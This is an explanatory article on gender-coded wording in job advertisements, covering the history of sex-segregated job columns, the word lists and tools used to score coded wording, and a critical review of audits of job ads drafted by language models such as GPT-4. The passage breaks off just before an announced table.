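# Gendered wording in AI-drafted job advertisements and its effect on who applies

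## Gender-coded wording and AI-drafted job ads

Gender-coded wording in a job advertisement is wording that readers associate with stereotypes of men or women, even though it names no sex. Employers used to choose this wording themselves. Many now give a job title and a few facts to a language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and start from the draft it writes. The question is whether the wording of these drafts affects who applies, and especially whether it leads fewer women to apply for jobs held mostly by men.

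Masculine-coded and feminine-coded ads can differ only slightly in wording. In *Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (2011), the psychologists Gaucher, Friesen and Kay wrote two versions of an ad for a registered nurse. In one, the employer is "determined to deliver superior medical treatment tailored to each individual patient". In the other, the employer is "committed" to "top quality health care that is sympathetic to the needs of our patients". Both describe the same duty, and neither mentions men or women. *Determined*, *superior* and *individual* are masculine-coded, meaning that they appear on published lists of words tied to stereotypes of men, as do *competitive*, *lead* and *analyse*. *Committed* and *sympathetic* are feminine-coded, as are *support*, *understand* and *interpersonal*. Neutral wording has few words from either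 list, or a balance of the two.

### Agentic and communal stereotypes

The lists are based on two beliefs that Eagly and Steffen (1984) describe in *Gender Stereotypes Stem From the Distribution of Women and Men Into Social Roles*. People tend to think of women as more communal, meaning selfless and concerned with others, and of men as more agentic, meaning self-assertive and motivated to master things. These beliefs are about averages and may be wrong about any particular person, but a job ad can carry a gender code as long as most readers know the stereotype.

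Eagly and Steffen traced gender stereotypes to the roles in which people see women and men. Someone who mostly sees women looking after a home and men going out to paid work will come to think of women as caring and men as assertive. Eagly's later social role theory extends the idea to occupations, across which women and men are still very unevenly spread, a pattern called occupational segregation. In 1960, half of all working women in the United States were in occupations that were more than 70 percent female, according to *Thinking about Occupational Sex-Typing*. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Occupations with the Smallest Share of Women Workers* includes plumbers, car mechanics, carpenters and electricians.

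Social role theory holds that people infer traits from roles, so an employer describing the ideal plumber may use agentic words simply because most plumbers are men. Gaucher and colleagues compare this explanation with one from social dominance theory, which holds that institutions tend to keep existing hierarchies in place and that masculine-coded wording is a covert practice that helps to keep women out of men's jobs. Social role theory also implies that ads for mostly female jobs should contain more feminine-coded words, but social dominance theory does not require this, because male advantage depends much more on keeping women out of men's jobs than on keeping men out of women's.

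### Explicit requests, grammatical gender and coded words

Research on "gendered job ads" covers several different things, and a finding about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

In an explicit request, the employer states which sex it wants, either in the ad ("man wanted") or through the heading above it, so the reader learns something definite about her chances of getting the job.

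Grammatical gender is set by the language, whereas the employer chooses the adjectives. *Does Gender-Fair Language Pay Off?* sorts languages by how much gender their grammar marks. Finnish, Turkish and Chinese do not mark gender on nouns or pronouns. English, Danish and Swedish have gendered pronouns such as *he* and *she* but leave most nouns for people unmarked, with exceptions such as *policeman*. In French, Italian and German every noun has a gender, so an employer writing in German has to choose which form of a job title to use. *Breaking Away From the Male Stereotype of a Specialist* gives the example of *Spezialist* for a male specialist and *Spezialistin* for a female one. German speakers commonly use the masculine title for a mixed group or for a person whose sex they do not know, which makes it ambiguous. *Data From the NeFeLaE Project* points out the same ambiguity in the French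 sentence "Les médecins sont arrivés" (the doctors have arrived), which can describe a group of men or a mixed group. Gender-fair forms avoid the ambiguity by covering both sexes, for instance by printing both titles.

Gender-coded wording can appear in any language and alongside any job title, since it requires neither an explicit request nor a grammatical ending. A German ad may have a gender-fair title and still ask for a dominant, competitive personality. An English ad for an "engineer" may use many agentic words even though the noun has no gender. Such wording is also a much weaker hint than a request or an ending, because a reader learns almost nothing from the word *competitive* about whether the employer would hire a woman.

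### Sex-segregated columns and the Bem experiments

For a long time, American employers could openly state which sex they wanted to hire. The Library of Congress reproduces a page of the *Chicago Tribune* from 1892 with the headings "Wanted-Male Help" and "Wanted-Female Help", and most newspapers kept separate listings into the late 1960s. In *Do Female–Owned Employment Agencies Mitigate Discrimination and Expand Opportunity for Women?*, Hunt and Moehling (2024) studied ads from 1950 and 1960, when specifying the applicant's sex was both legal and standard. They note that an employer who was open to anyone but advertised in only one section would probably not reach both sexes, because job seekers read the columns for their own sex. Separate columns could therefore keep women from applying without discouraging them, because they never saw the ad, whereas coded wording does not hide an ad from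 women.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned sex discrimination in employment, but newspapers kept printing job ads in separate "male" and "female" columns for years. In 1965 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforced the ban, ruled that employers could go on using the columns. Voss (2019), in *Help Wanted*, describes how the newly founded National Organization for Women made the agency's inaction one of its first targets. In 1968 the agency issued a guideline that treated placing an ad in either column as an expression of preference. Pedriana and Abraham (2006), in *Now You See Them, Now You Don't*, tracked major newspapers year by year and found that they collectively refused to merge their columns from 1966 to 1970, even after the 1968 guideline, and that nearly all merged them between 1971 and 1973.

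The *Pittsburgh Press*, one of the holdouts, took its case to the U.S. Supreme Court. Under pressure, it had renamed its columns in October 1969, changing "Male Help Wanted" to "Jobs – Male Interest" and likewise for women, but advertisers still chose the column. On a Sunday in January 1970, an employment agency offered accountants $10,000 in the male column and $6,000 in the female one. The newspaper pointed to a notice above the columns telling job seekers to assume that advertisers would consider either sex. In June 1973 the Court ruled five to four that the city of Pittsburgh could forbid the columns for jobs covered by its anti-discrimination ordinance. The majority thought that an ad under such a heading conveyed essentially the same message as an openly discriminatory one.

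Whether the headings put anyone off was a question for psychologists, and Sandra Bem and Daryl Bem published two experiments on it in 1973, which Gaucher and colleagues summarise. In the first, participants read ads for jobs that men traditionally held, such as telephone lineman, and jobs that women traditionally held, such as stewardess. The ads came in three versions:

- sex-biased ads referred to men as the candidates for the men's jobs and to women as the candidates for the women's jobs;
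- unbiased ads referred to both sexes;
- sex-reversed ads called for women to do the men's jobs and men to do the women's.

Women showed the most interest in the traditionally male jobs when the ads asked for women, less when the ads were unbiased, and the least when the ads referred only to men.

The second experiment changed the arrangement of the ads but not their text. Women rated jobs from a real newspaper page. Half saw the ads as printed, under male and female headings, and half saw the same ads in a single alphabetical list. The women who read the single list rated the traditionally male jobs higher than the women who saw the headings did. Both groups also saw a disclaimer with the same wording as the *Pittsburgh Press* notice, but the headings still made a difference. This design is cleaner than the first because only the arrangement of the page can explain the gap.

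Both experiments measured stated interest, not applications, and both tested a very strong signal. A woman who passes over a job under "Male Interest" may be making a sensible guess that the employer would turn her down, whatever the tone of the ad, and the accountants' salaries suggest that she would often have been right to expect worse treatment. The Bem experiments therefore show that job seekers respond when an ad indicates which sex the employer has in mind, but they don't show whether a few agentic adjectives have a similar effect.

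After separate job columns for men and women disappeared in the United States, Gaucher and colleagues proposed that ads still conveyed the sex of the ideal candidate, but more subtly, through their wording. They ran experiments to test the idea. Explicit requests for one sex lasted longer elsewhere, and Hunt and Moehling cite research on them in Austria after 2005 and on a Chinese online job board.

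### How a language model drafts an ad

A drafting assistant is a tool built on a language model that writes a job ad, or a first draft of one, for an employer. Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022) used the simplest version in *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*. They gave GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model far weaker than today's, instructions such as "Write a job ad for a {job}", filling in only the job title. An employer would normally add facts such as the pay, location, main duties and qualifications.

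The model turns this into an ad one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it takes the instruction, the employer's facts and whatever it has already written, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training, during which developers adjust the model until it is good at predicting the next token in an enormous body of existing writing. Much of that writing comes from the web, where job ads are plentiful.

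Suppose a draft ad for a sales job begins "We are looking for someone". If the sales ads in the training text tended to continue with *driven* or *ambitious*, the model will give those words a high probability. For a care assistant, the likelier continuation might be *compassionate*. The job title alone is enough to bring in the association, even if the employer never mentions sex. A model can pick up this pattern whether the people who wrote the original ads were describing the workers they saw around them or trying to keep women out of men's jobs.

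The employer's facts, such as the salary and postcode, determine only part of the ad. The model fills in the descriptions of the company and the kind of applicant the company wants, and these passages leave the most room for words like *determined* and *supportive*.

A model's job ads can differ from the average ad in its original training text. After the first round of training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its output, which can shift its wording in directions that are hard to predict. The model also selects tokens partly at random, so the same instruction produces a different ad each time. GPT-3 once opened an ad with "Handsome carpenter with an eye for detail needed", which gave Borchers and colleagues the title of their paper. It was one of thousands of ads they generated, and an unusual one, since *handsome* comes close to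 asking outright for a man. Finding out what a model usually writes requires collecting many drafts and counting how often gendered wording appears in them.

Borchers and colleagues also separate two harms that such text might cause. Representational harm occurs in the text itself, when it repeats the idea that some jobs suit one sex, while allocational harm is the loss of something tangible, such as work or pay. They note that earlier research had shown that GPT models reflect occupational stereotypes, which made representational harm a real risk, but that nobody had shown how it led to allocational harm.

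### From the draft to the workforce

A model's choice of words can change who does a job only if every step in between happens.

1. The model writes a draft that is more masculine-coded than the ad the employer would otherwise have published. If it only matches what people write anyway, switching to AI changes nothing.
2. The employer leaves the coded words in. Recruiters can cut or rewrite a draft, or paste the duties into a house template and throw the rest away.
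3. The published ad reaches people who might apply, and they read the text. Some will look at the title, the pay and the location and go no further.
4. Women respond to the wording differently from men. The usual explanation is anticipated belonging, which means how far a reader expects to fit in with the people who hold the job. Masculine-coded words may suggest a workplace full of men, and a woman may then doubt that she would fit in.
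5. The response alters the applicant pool. Somebody who finds a job slightly less appealing may apply all the same, especially if she needs the work. And if the wording puts off men and women in equal proportion, the pool shrinks but its female share, the percentage of applicants who are women, stays where it was.
6. The different pool leads to different hires, and over time to a different workforce. An employer with two hundred applicants for one post might well have picked the same person from a hundred and ninety.
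7. The new workforce affects how employers describe the job next time, and developers train later models on those descriptions.

If any link in this chain breaks, the effect stops. A partial break weakens the effect, and these reductions add up quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that a job attracts 40 women and 60 men, and that a heavily masculine-coded ad would drive away one woman in ten. If employers remove the masculine-coded wording from half of all such drafts before publication, the average loss is two women per job instead of four. The female share of the applicant pool then falls from 40 percent to 38.8 percent.

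Social role theory suggests that employers describe a job by thinking of the men who do it. If so, ads for mostly male occupations will contain more masculine-coded words even if those words don't bother any readers. Finding such words in ads for engineers therefore doesn't show whether they keep women from applying. Testing that requires changing the words while keeping the job the same, then seeing who applies.

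## How gendered wording is scored

To compare the wording of thousands of ads, researchers have to turn each ad into a number or a label. Most methods start from a word list that Gaucher and colleagues published in 2011. Some newer methods use word embeddings, which can also score words that are not on the list, and others are trained on ads in which employers explicitly stated which sex they wanted.

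### The word list and the percentage score

Gaucher and colleagues took their words from earlier psychology papers, some of which listed agentic and communal words and others personality traits that people regard as masculine or feminine. The oldest source is Sandra Bem's 1974 trait inventory. The list has 42 masculine and 40 feminine entries. Many are stems that match any word beginning with the same letters, so *compet-* covers *competitive*, *competing* and *competent*, and *respon-* covers *responsible* and *responsibilities*. Because the list comes from personality research, it also includes words that hardly any employer would print in an ad, such as *greedy*, *reckless* and *nag*.

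Software counts the words in an ad that match each half of the list and divides by the length of the ad:

masculine score = (masculine-coded words ÷ all words) × 100

The feminine score works the same way. Each ad therefore has two scores, and an ad with a high masculine score can also have a high feminine one. Across 493 ads from two Canadian job sites, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.10.

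Those ads had an average masculine score of 0.83 percent and an average feminine score of 0.63 percent. In a 250-word ad, that is about two words of each kind. Ads for mostly male occupations, such as plumber and engineer, scored 0.97 percent on masculine wording, and ads for mostly female occupations scored 0.70 percent. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about two-thirds of a word in a 250-word ad.

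Feminine wording did not differ reliably between the two groups (0.57 and 0.67 percent), and a second sample of 3,640 ads for student work placements showed the same pattern. Gaucher and colleagues took this as evidence against social role theory, which predicts a difference. The word count seems like weak evidence for that conclusion, because the result could also occur if the word list left out some of the feminine-coded words employers use.

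The masculine-coded ads that the same researchers wrote for their experiments averaged 8.4 percent, about ten times the density of the real ones.

### Labels, with a worked example

Employers who check an ad online usually see a label, such as "masculine-coded". Gender Decoder, a free website by Kat Matfield, compares a pasted ad with word lists that build on the 2011 one. A University of Oregon guide recommends it to people writing job ads and describes the analysis as mainly a tally of masculine and feminine words. In *Understanding Gender-coded Wording in Job Postings with Word-vectors and BERT*, Ji ran a software version of the tool on real ads and explains how it assigns labels. An ad is neutral if the two counts are equal, masculine-coded if it has more masculine-coded words, and feminine-coded if it has more feminine-coded words. The tool also has "strongly" masculine and feminine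 labels, but a lead of one word is enough for the ordinary label.

Take this invented ad, which is exactly 50 words long:

> We are hiring an office manager for our Leeds branch. You will order supplies, lead a team of four, analyse monthly spending and support visiting staff. You need two years of experience in a similar job. We offer 28 days of paid holiday, a pension and free parking on site.

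*Lead* and *analyse* match the masculine list and *support* matches the feminine one. The masculine score is 2 ÷ 50 × 100 = 4 percent, the feminine score is 2 percent, and the label is "masculine-coded".

Replacing *analyse* with *understand*, a swap that Gaucher and colleagues made in one of their own test ads, reverses the scores. The ad now has one masculine-coded word and two feminine-coded words, so its label changes to "feminine-coded". If the employer writes *check* instead, each list has one match and the ad is neutral. All three versions describe the same job and differ in only one of their 50 words.

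The label also ignores length. If the employer adds 200 uncoded words about the company's history, the ad's masculine score drops from 4 percent to 0.8 percent, about average for a real ad, but the ad is still labelled "masculine-coded". An ad with twelve masculine-coded words and eleven feminine-coded ones gets the same label.

Other tools use different cutoffs. *Gender decoder*, from the hiring software company Compono, uses the 2011 list but treats a gap of one or two words as a "subtle lean". It counts an ad as coded at a gap of three to five words and as strongly coded at six or more. By that standard, the office manager ad has only a subtle lean.

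Real ads get their labels on equally thin evidence. DataIQ's *Finding the right words* reports that Gender Decoder labelled a 100-word ad for a data scientist masculine-coded because it contained *driven*, *analysis* and *analysing*, and only one feminine-coded word, *understanding*. *Analysis* and *analysing* describe a data scientist's everyday work. *Driven* is not on the 2011 list, so Gender Decoder must use additional words.

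Ji found the same problem on a larger scale, though without describing it that way. The tool labelled 1,687 of 2,253 ads for data analysts, or three-quarters, masculine-coded or strongly masculine-coded. But the stem *analy-* matches *analyst*, so the tool can count a masculine-coded word each time an ad names the job.

### Graded scores

A graded score avoids abrupt changes from one label to another. In *Gender Bias in the Job Market*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) imitated the scores of Textio and Unitive, two commercial services that checked job ads for employers. For the Textio version, they took the difference between the counts of masculine and feminine words and used an S-shaped function to scale it to between −1 and 1. For the Unitive version, they added up a weight for each word, with *guy* weighted more heavily than *ambitious*. Borchers and colleagues later scored GPT-3's ads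 with their own composite score.

Both services had started from the 2011 list, but their own lists had come to differ widely. Tang and colleagues submitted the 50,000 most frequent words in English-language LinkedIn ads to each service and recorded which ones it flagged. Textio flagged 296 words and Unitive flagged 843, with only 102 in common.

### Word embeddings

A word list scores only the words on it. *Tenacious* counts for nothing, for instance, even though *persist* is masculine-coded. Word embeddings make it possible to score unlisted words too. An embedding program processes a large body of text and assigns each word a vector (a long row of numbers) so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors.

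Subtracting the vector for *she* from the vector for *he* gives a direction, and *father* minus *mother* gives nearly the same one. A word whose vector points that way counts as masculine. Researchers usually measure how closely two vectors align with cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Hu, Al-Ani and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Gender Bias in Job Advertisements With Text-Level Bias Mitigation*, used this idea to score whole ads. They averaged the vectors of all the words in an ad to get one vector for the text, then compared it with every word on a masculine list and every word on a feminine list:

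embedding score = (average cosine similarity to the masculine words) − (average cosine similarity to the feminine words)

If the two averages were 0.42 and 0.38, the ad would score 0.04, which is slightly masculine. Every word in the ad contributes to the score, so replacing one usually moves it a little instead of reversing it.

Hu and colleagues combined this with a count-based score, which is the difference between the two counts divided by the larger count. The office manager ad would get (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5 on the count-based score, and −0.5 after *understand* replaces *analyse*.

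Embeddings record which words occur in similar contexts, which may not match how readers perceive those words. If texts about pipes and boilers mostly mention men, *pipe* and *boiler* may score as masculine, and the score then measures the occupation as much as the tone of the ad. Embeddings can also fail to separate the two lists. Ji trained embeddings on the data analyst ads and searched for stems close to the listed ones. The suggested masculine stems included *support-*, which is on the feminine list, and *manag-* and *execut-* were suggested for both lists. Ji thought these results promising, but the overlap more likely arises because masculine-coded and feminine-coded words appear in the same sentences in ads for a single occupation, so their vectors end up close together.

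Embedding whole sentences should help capture context that a word list misses. Dikshit, Bouamor and Habash (2024), in *Investigating Gender Bias in STEM Job Advertisements*, point out that a word list treats "a competitive member" of a team and "competitive remuneration" alike, although only the first describes a person. They split 6,031 academic job ads in science and engineering into sentences, embedded each sentence and used a program to group the embeddings into three clusters.

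Dikshit and colleagues then used the 2011 list to name the clusters. They called one agentic because 5.4 percent of its words were masculine-coded, another communal because 3.8 percent of its words were feminine-coded, and the third balanced. Because the names depend on the list, the clusters are hard to use as an independent check on it. The clusters also overlapped, and one sentence in the agentic cluster includes the description "organized, meticulous, efficient, and flexible", which is not a typical stereotype of men.

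### Scores learned from ads that state a preferred sex

In places where employers still ask for a man or a woman, researchers can use those requests to score wording. They collect ads that state a preference, remove the words that state it, and train a model to predict the preference from the remaining text. They then apply the model to ads that state no preference. A score of 0.7 might mean that the model estimates a 70 percent chance that an employer using this wording would have asked for a man.

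The word weights then come from what employers did rather than from a psychologist's list, and the vocabulary can be much larger. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) draws on work by Chaturvedi and colleagues covering 3,113 words that each appeared at least ten times in 13,735 ads aimed at men or at women. It sorts these words by hand into hard skills, soft skills, personality or appearance, and flexibility.

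Those groups show that such a score can pick up much more than tone. If employers mostly ask for men when they need drivers, *licence* will count as masculine, and even careful rewriting won't remove it from an ad for a driver. The score measures which sex employers tend to want for similar work, whether or not the wording affects readers.

### Job duties, context and word stems

Word lists also flag words that an ad needs to describe the job. An ad for an accountant has to mention analysis, and an ad for a nursery job has to mention children, even though *child-* is on the feminine list. Many ads have a section headed "Responsibilities", and that heading alone counts as a feminine-coded word. Vrentzou (2023), in *Human Associations of Gender in Job Vacancies Compared to Gender Bias*, coded ads by hand for this reason, noting that automatic tools flag "data analytics" although the field has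 no other name.

The experiments behind the list didn't separate these uses either. One of the masculine-coded test ads from Gaucher and colleagues has the line "We boast a competitive compensation package", where *competitive* describes the pay.

The traits also don't always appear in ads for the jobs that the stereotype would suggest. *Responsible team players wanted* (2018) matches traits from Bem's inventory with the skills that employers ask for. Analytical skills fit the stereotype, appearing in 3.2 percent of ads for mostly male jobs and 0.6 percent of ads for mostly female ones. But leadership appears more often in ads for mostly female jobs (9.9 percent) than in ads for mostly male ones (5.9 percent). A tool that counts *lead-* as masculine will therefore find a masculine-coded word in many ads for mostly female jobs.

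German makes the matching harder because it joins words into long compounds. *Towards gender-inclusive job postings* (Mihaljević, Müller and colleagues, 2022) compared four German checking tools, all drawing on research into agentic and communal traits. One of them, FührMINT, counts words such as *Pflegefachkraft* (nursing professional) as both communal and agentic, because they contain a communal stem for care and an agentic stem for strength. One of its five most frequent masculine words was *Führerschein* (driving licence), which begins like *führen* (to lead).

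### Four tools on the same ads

Mihaljević and colleagues ran all four tools on 86,132 real ads. The tools gave very different pictures of the same labour market:

| Tool | Feminine (%) | Masculine (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FührMINT | 73.7 | 16.9 | 9.5 |
| BetterAds | 11.7 | 82.3 | 6.0 |
| 100W | 16.2 | 81.6 | 2.2 |
| Stafff | 33.9 | 43.9 | 22.2 |

All four tools gave the same label to only 11.6 percent of the ads. If each had assigned its labels at random in the proportions above, all four would have matched on about 5 percent.

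The tools disagree partly because they classify the same words differently. BetterAds classifies *Teamfähigkeit*, the ability to work in a team, as masculine, while FührMINT and 100W classify it as feminine. All four tools assign the same gender to only 40 terms.

An ad's label also depends on the cut-offs. On a scale from 0 to 1, 100W calls an ad neutral only if it scores between 0.85 and 0.9, and it labels an ad masculine if it contains no coded words. When Mihaljević and colleagues replaced this rule with a simple comparison of the number of masculine and feminine words, half of the ads 100W had labelled masculine became feminine.

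Counts from different English word lists can differ just as much. *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023) applies two dictionaries of gendered words to the same collections of text, which were not job ads. One collection had 93 masculine and 79 feminine words according to the first dictionary, but 13 masculine and 74 feminine words according to the second.

All four German tools agreed on which of two ads was more feminine about 26 percent of the time, more than twice as often as they agreed on a label. The three tools tested on ads sorted by field also ranked health, care and social services at or near the top for feminine wording. An average over thousands of ads is therefore safer to use than the label on any one ad, because many of the accidental matches cancel out. But if care jobs score as feminine because their ads have to mention care, averaging won't remove that error, because it is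 consistent across ads.

### Whether readers hear the words as gendered

The best check on a score would be a large set of real ads with measurements of how strongly each one puts women off. Mihaljević and colleagues note that no such set was available to them. Researchers have instead asked readers for their impressions, and the results are mixed.

Tang and colleagues surveyed 469 online workers and 273 students and found that readers noticed gender bias in job ads, broadly in line with the scores. Vrentzou found much less agreement between readers' judgments and the scores. She examined three datasets and took 200 ads from the one with the most gendered words. She cut each ad to about three sentences and coded it using published word lists. By that coding, 94 ads were mainly feminine, 55 mainly masculine and 51 neither. Then 60 people judged whether each ad's author favoured a particular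 gender, with six women and six men reading each ad. As groups, the women saw no preferred gender in 170 of the 200 ads and the men saw none in 153.

Her method makes that result somewhat more likely, because she recorded "no preference" whenever no answer got a majority. The question was also demanding, since a reader may find *assertive* masculine without thinking that the employer wants a man. Both surveys could be right if high-scoring ads sound a little more masculine on average but most ads sound neutral to most people.

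When Vrentzou's readers did see a gender preference, it was often because of the job itself. They pointed to phrases such as "Motor Mechanic" and "Truck Drivers", which no list of personality traits would include.

Readers' reports may also miss part of the effect. When Gaucher and colleagues asked participants what had shaped their impressions of the test ads, none mentioned the wording, yet they had estimated that fewer women worked in the jobs with masculine-coded ads. So a word could affect readers who wouldn't recognize it as gendered. But those ads had ten times the usual density of coded words, and the result doesn't show that each word on the list contributes.

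Some of the words' gender codings may be out of date. Bem's inventory is more than fifty years old, and Tang and colleagues cite research finding that women have become less likely to describe themselves with its feminine traits. That is a change in how women see themselves, and stereotypes may have changed more slowly. Still, Vrentzou's readers did not strongly associate *independent* and *autonomous* with either gender, though the 2011 list codes both as masculine. The list codes *commit* and related words as feminine. Women mostly agreed, but men mostly read them as masculine.

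## Audits of ads written by language models

Few audits compare a model's drafts with a fair set of human-written ads, so most can't show whether the drafts are more masculine-coded than the ads they replace. The most striking result comes from a University of Vienna poster that labels each ad but gives no figures for how many coded words the ads contain.

### The Vienna audit

Yanni, in *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, compared 836 ads by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, with 839 human-written ads from Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing website. Yanni used varied prompts that told GPT-4 to write as a recruiter, capped each draft at 480 tokens (roughly 360 words), and set the temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, to a moderate 0.7. The gender labels came from the 2011 word list by Gaucher and colleagues.

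| Ads | Masculine-coded (%) | Feminine-coded (%) | Neutral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.5 | 7.9 | 13.6 |
| Human-written | 15.1 | 15.5 | 69.4 |

Masculine-coded ads outnumbered feminine-coded ones by almost ten to one in GPT-4's output, while the human-written ads were evenly split. Yanni concludes that GPT-4 has a significant male bias. Each set had more than 800 ads, so chance can't explain a gap this wide, but Yanni's setup for the comparison might explain much of it.

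### Other explanations for the Vienna gap

One extra masculine-coded word per ad could be enough to explain the gap between GPT-4's ads and the human-written ones. Suppose that a lead of one coded word determines an ad's label, as it does in Gender Decoder. Adding the word *analytical* to each of the 839 human-written ads would then make every neutral ad masculine-coded and leave the masculine-coded ads unchanged. The masculine-coded share would rise from 15.1 to 84.5 percent, which is higher than GPT-4's. Yanni reports neither the cut-off for a label nor the number of coded words per ad, so GPT-4 may have used many masculine-coded words in each ad or may just have put *analytical* in most of them.

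The words themselves make the milder reading plausible. Yanni lists *analytical*, *decisions* and *competitor* as frequent masculine-coded words in GPT-4's ads. Most office jobs involve some analysis and some decisions, and a *competitor* in a job ad is usually a rival company. If the software grouped words by stem, *competitor* could also stand for "competitive salary", a common phrase in job ads. The frequent masculine-coded words in the human-written ads were *active*, *superior* and *confident*, which sound more like a stereotype of men than GPT-4's words do.

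These lists also suggest that the two sets of ads covered different jobs. *Analytical* and *competitor* would suit ads for marketing or finance jobs, where *kind* and *honest*, two frequent feminine-coded words in the human-written ads, would be odd. Yanni does not report matching the ads by occupation. If the prompts covered more analyst and manager jobs than the Hugging Face ads did, GPT-4's ads could have received more masculine labels even if it wrote exactly as a person would.

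Length may matter too, because a longer ad has more room for coded words. The human-written ads in Vienna had surprisingly few, and almost seven in ten were neutral. Only about one in five would be neutral if coded words fell at random at the rate in Gaucher and colleagues' Canadian ads, about two masculine and two feminine words per 250 words, and neutral meant equal counts. Perhaps the human-written texts were very short, Yanni's neutral label allowed a small difference between the counts, or the software missed many of the words.

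But length can't explain why GPT-4's ads were masculine-coded ten times as often as feminine-coded. The human-written ads leaned masculine about as often as they leaned feminine, so longer ads with the same mix of words would have done the same. With 13.6 percent neutral, about 43 percent would have been masculine-coded and 43 percent feminine-coded.

Part of the tilt may come from Yanni's decision to exclude the feminine-coded heading "Responsibilities:" from the GPT-4 count to avoid distortion. This is sensible because the heading doesn't describe anyone's character, but Yanni still counted *analytical*, which often describes a task rather than a person's character. If most of GPT-4's drafts had the heading, the exclusion removed one feminine-coded word from most of them, which could change many labels by the arithmetic above. The poster mentions the exclusion only for GPT-4's ads. If Yanni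 counted the heading in the human-written ads, the comparison is even less fair.

The 480-token cap could have had a similar effect by cutting off the ends of longer drafts. Job ads often close with a line such as "We are committed to equal opportunity", and *committed* is feminine-coded.

The Vienna audit is therefore fairly good evidence that the ads GPT-4 wrote under these prompts contained more masculine-coded than feminine-coded words. It is weak evidence that GPT-4's ads were more masculine than those a person would have written for the same jobs, and it does not show how large any difference is.

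### Vendors' claims

Two companies that sell software for checking job ads have run their own audits. Both have an interest in finding problems that their software can fix, and both scored the ads on their own scales, so their figures are not independent evidence.

Develop Diverse claims that GPT-4's ads were 29.3 percent more biased than human-written ones, in a study of 1,439 ads. That figure is the relative drop in average score, from 57.8 for the human-written ads to 40.9 for GPT-4's, on a scale from 1 to 100 where higher scores mean more inclusive wording. The design is better than the Vienna study's in one respect, because GPT-4 wrote ads for the same job titles as the human-written ads. But the company's linguist explained diversity and inclusion to GPT-4 and asked for inclusive ads, so the result doesn't describe what the model writes by default.

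That overall score covers age, disability and other characteristics besides gender. Scores were lower in GPT-4's ads than in the human-written ads for both women (48.1, down from 61.3) and men (88.4, down from 93.7). Wording that scores as less welcoming to everyone may just be longer or contain more corporate jargon. The gap between the men's and women's scores is a closer measure of gender coding, and it widened from about 32 points to 40.

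The human baseline was also unstable. In February 2023, Develop Diverse claimed that women faced 40 percent more bias from ChatGPT's ads than from human-written ones, and the overall averages were 39 for ChatGPT and 65 for people. About a year later, the model's average had barely moved, but the human average had dropped to 58. That seven-point drop is large compared with the 17-point gap between GPT-4 and people. The company attributes the drop to a decline in human writing, but it could also come from a different sample of ads or from ChatGPT itself, since by then some of the ads that the company collected online and counted as human-written may have started as ChatGPT drafts.

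Textio's *ChatGPT writes job posts* reaches a milder conclusion about gender. With bare prompts such as "Write a job post for a frontend engineer", the ads were mostly gender-neutral or close to it, and Textio found more problems with race and age. Bias rose as the prompts became more specific, even with details as harmless as "has a design background". Employers usually supply details, so an audit that gives a model only job titles could miss some of the bias that occurs in practice.

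Textio also noticed that ChatGPT's ads for the same job were nearly interchangeable. All the software engineer ads received close to the same score. This is a problem for any audit that counts drafts, because near-copies are not independent observations. If GPT-4 repeats a stock phrase about analytical skills, that one phrase can make hundreds of ads masculine-coded.

The two vendors used different prompts and different scales, so their results don't directly contradict each other. They can't confirm the Vienna result either.

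### Newer models and other languages

No published audit of model-written job ads appears to name a model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest named models are GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024, which Develop Diverse compared on ten jobs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 54.9 on the company's scale, GPT-4o 46.1 and Gemini 1.5 32.2. The test was small and included no human-written ads. Still, the 23-point gap between the best and worst models is larger than the 17-point gap between GPT-4 and human writers in the company's larger study. A result for one model may therefore be a poor guide to another from the same year, and an even poorer guide to the models employers use now.

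Recent studies have mostly tested related tasks, such as responding to job ads. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied to Recruitment* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download. When the models played recruiters, they scored female candidates 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale if the ad used agentic rather than communal wording. Male candidates' scores did not change significantly. When the same models played job seekers, the female characters rated agentic and communal ads almost equally, at 8.35 and 8.47. Agentic wording could therefore harm women through automated screening even if no woman minded reading it, but the tests don't show which wording the models would use when writing an ad. *Who Gets the Callback?* also tested responses to existing ads, by having models recommend candidates for 332,044 real Indian job ads.

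There also seem to be no audits of model-written ads in languages other than English. In the closest German work, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) uses the FührMINT project's lists of agentic and communal words to compare model-written résumés for women and men, and finds no broad difference in either kind of word. This is some reason to doubt that every model attaches agentic words to men whenever it writes about work. But a résumé describes a particular person's history, which leaves less room than an ad does for stock descriptions of an ideal candidate.

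Models writing in French and Italian have a more basic problem with grammatical gender. Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024) examined 52,000 French and 2,500 Italian cover letters written by seven models. Masculine forms were twice as common as feminine ones in French and eight times as common in Italian. *Job Unfair* (2025), which includes a manual analysis of 4,500 completions of job-related sentences in two languages, also finds that models have difficulty with gender-neutral expressions, especially outside English. An audit of French or Italian ads would therefore have to score job titles and coded words separately, because a masculine title could otherwise hide any gender coding in the adjectives.

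*Gender bias in large language models*, a Brazilian article, uses word embeddings to score 34,881 existing ads collected for the study from LinkedIn and Vagas.com between August 2022 and February 2023. No model wrote ads for the study, so despite its title it doesn't fill the gap for Portuguese. The scores also changed considerably with the settings of the embeddings and the choice of gendered words.

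### A general shift or a shift by occupation

A model could change how masculine-coded job ads are in two ways. In a general shift, it would add masculine-coded words to ads for every job. In a shift by occupation, it would exaggerate the difference between jobs, making ads for engineers more masculine-coded and ads for nurses less so.

The two models in this table are invented, and the human baseline is the masculine score of Gaucher and colleagues' Canadian ads:

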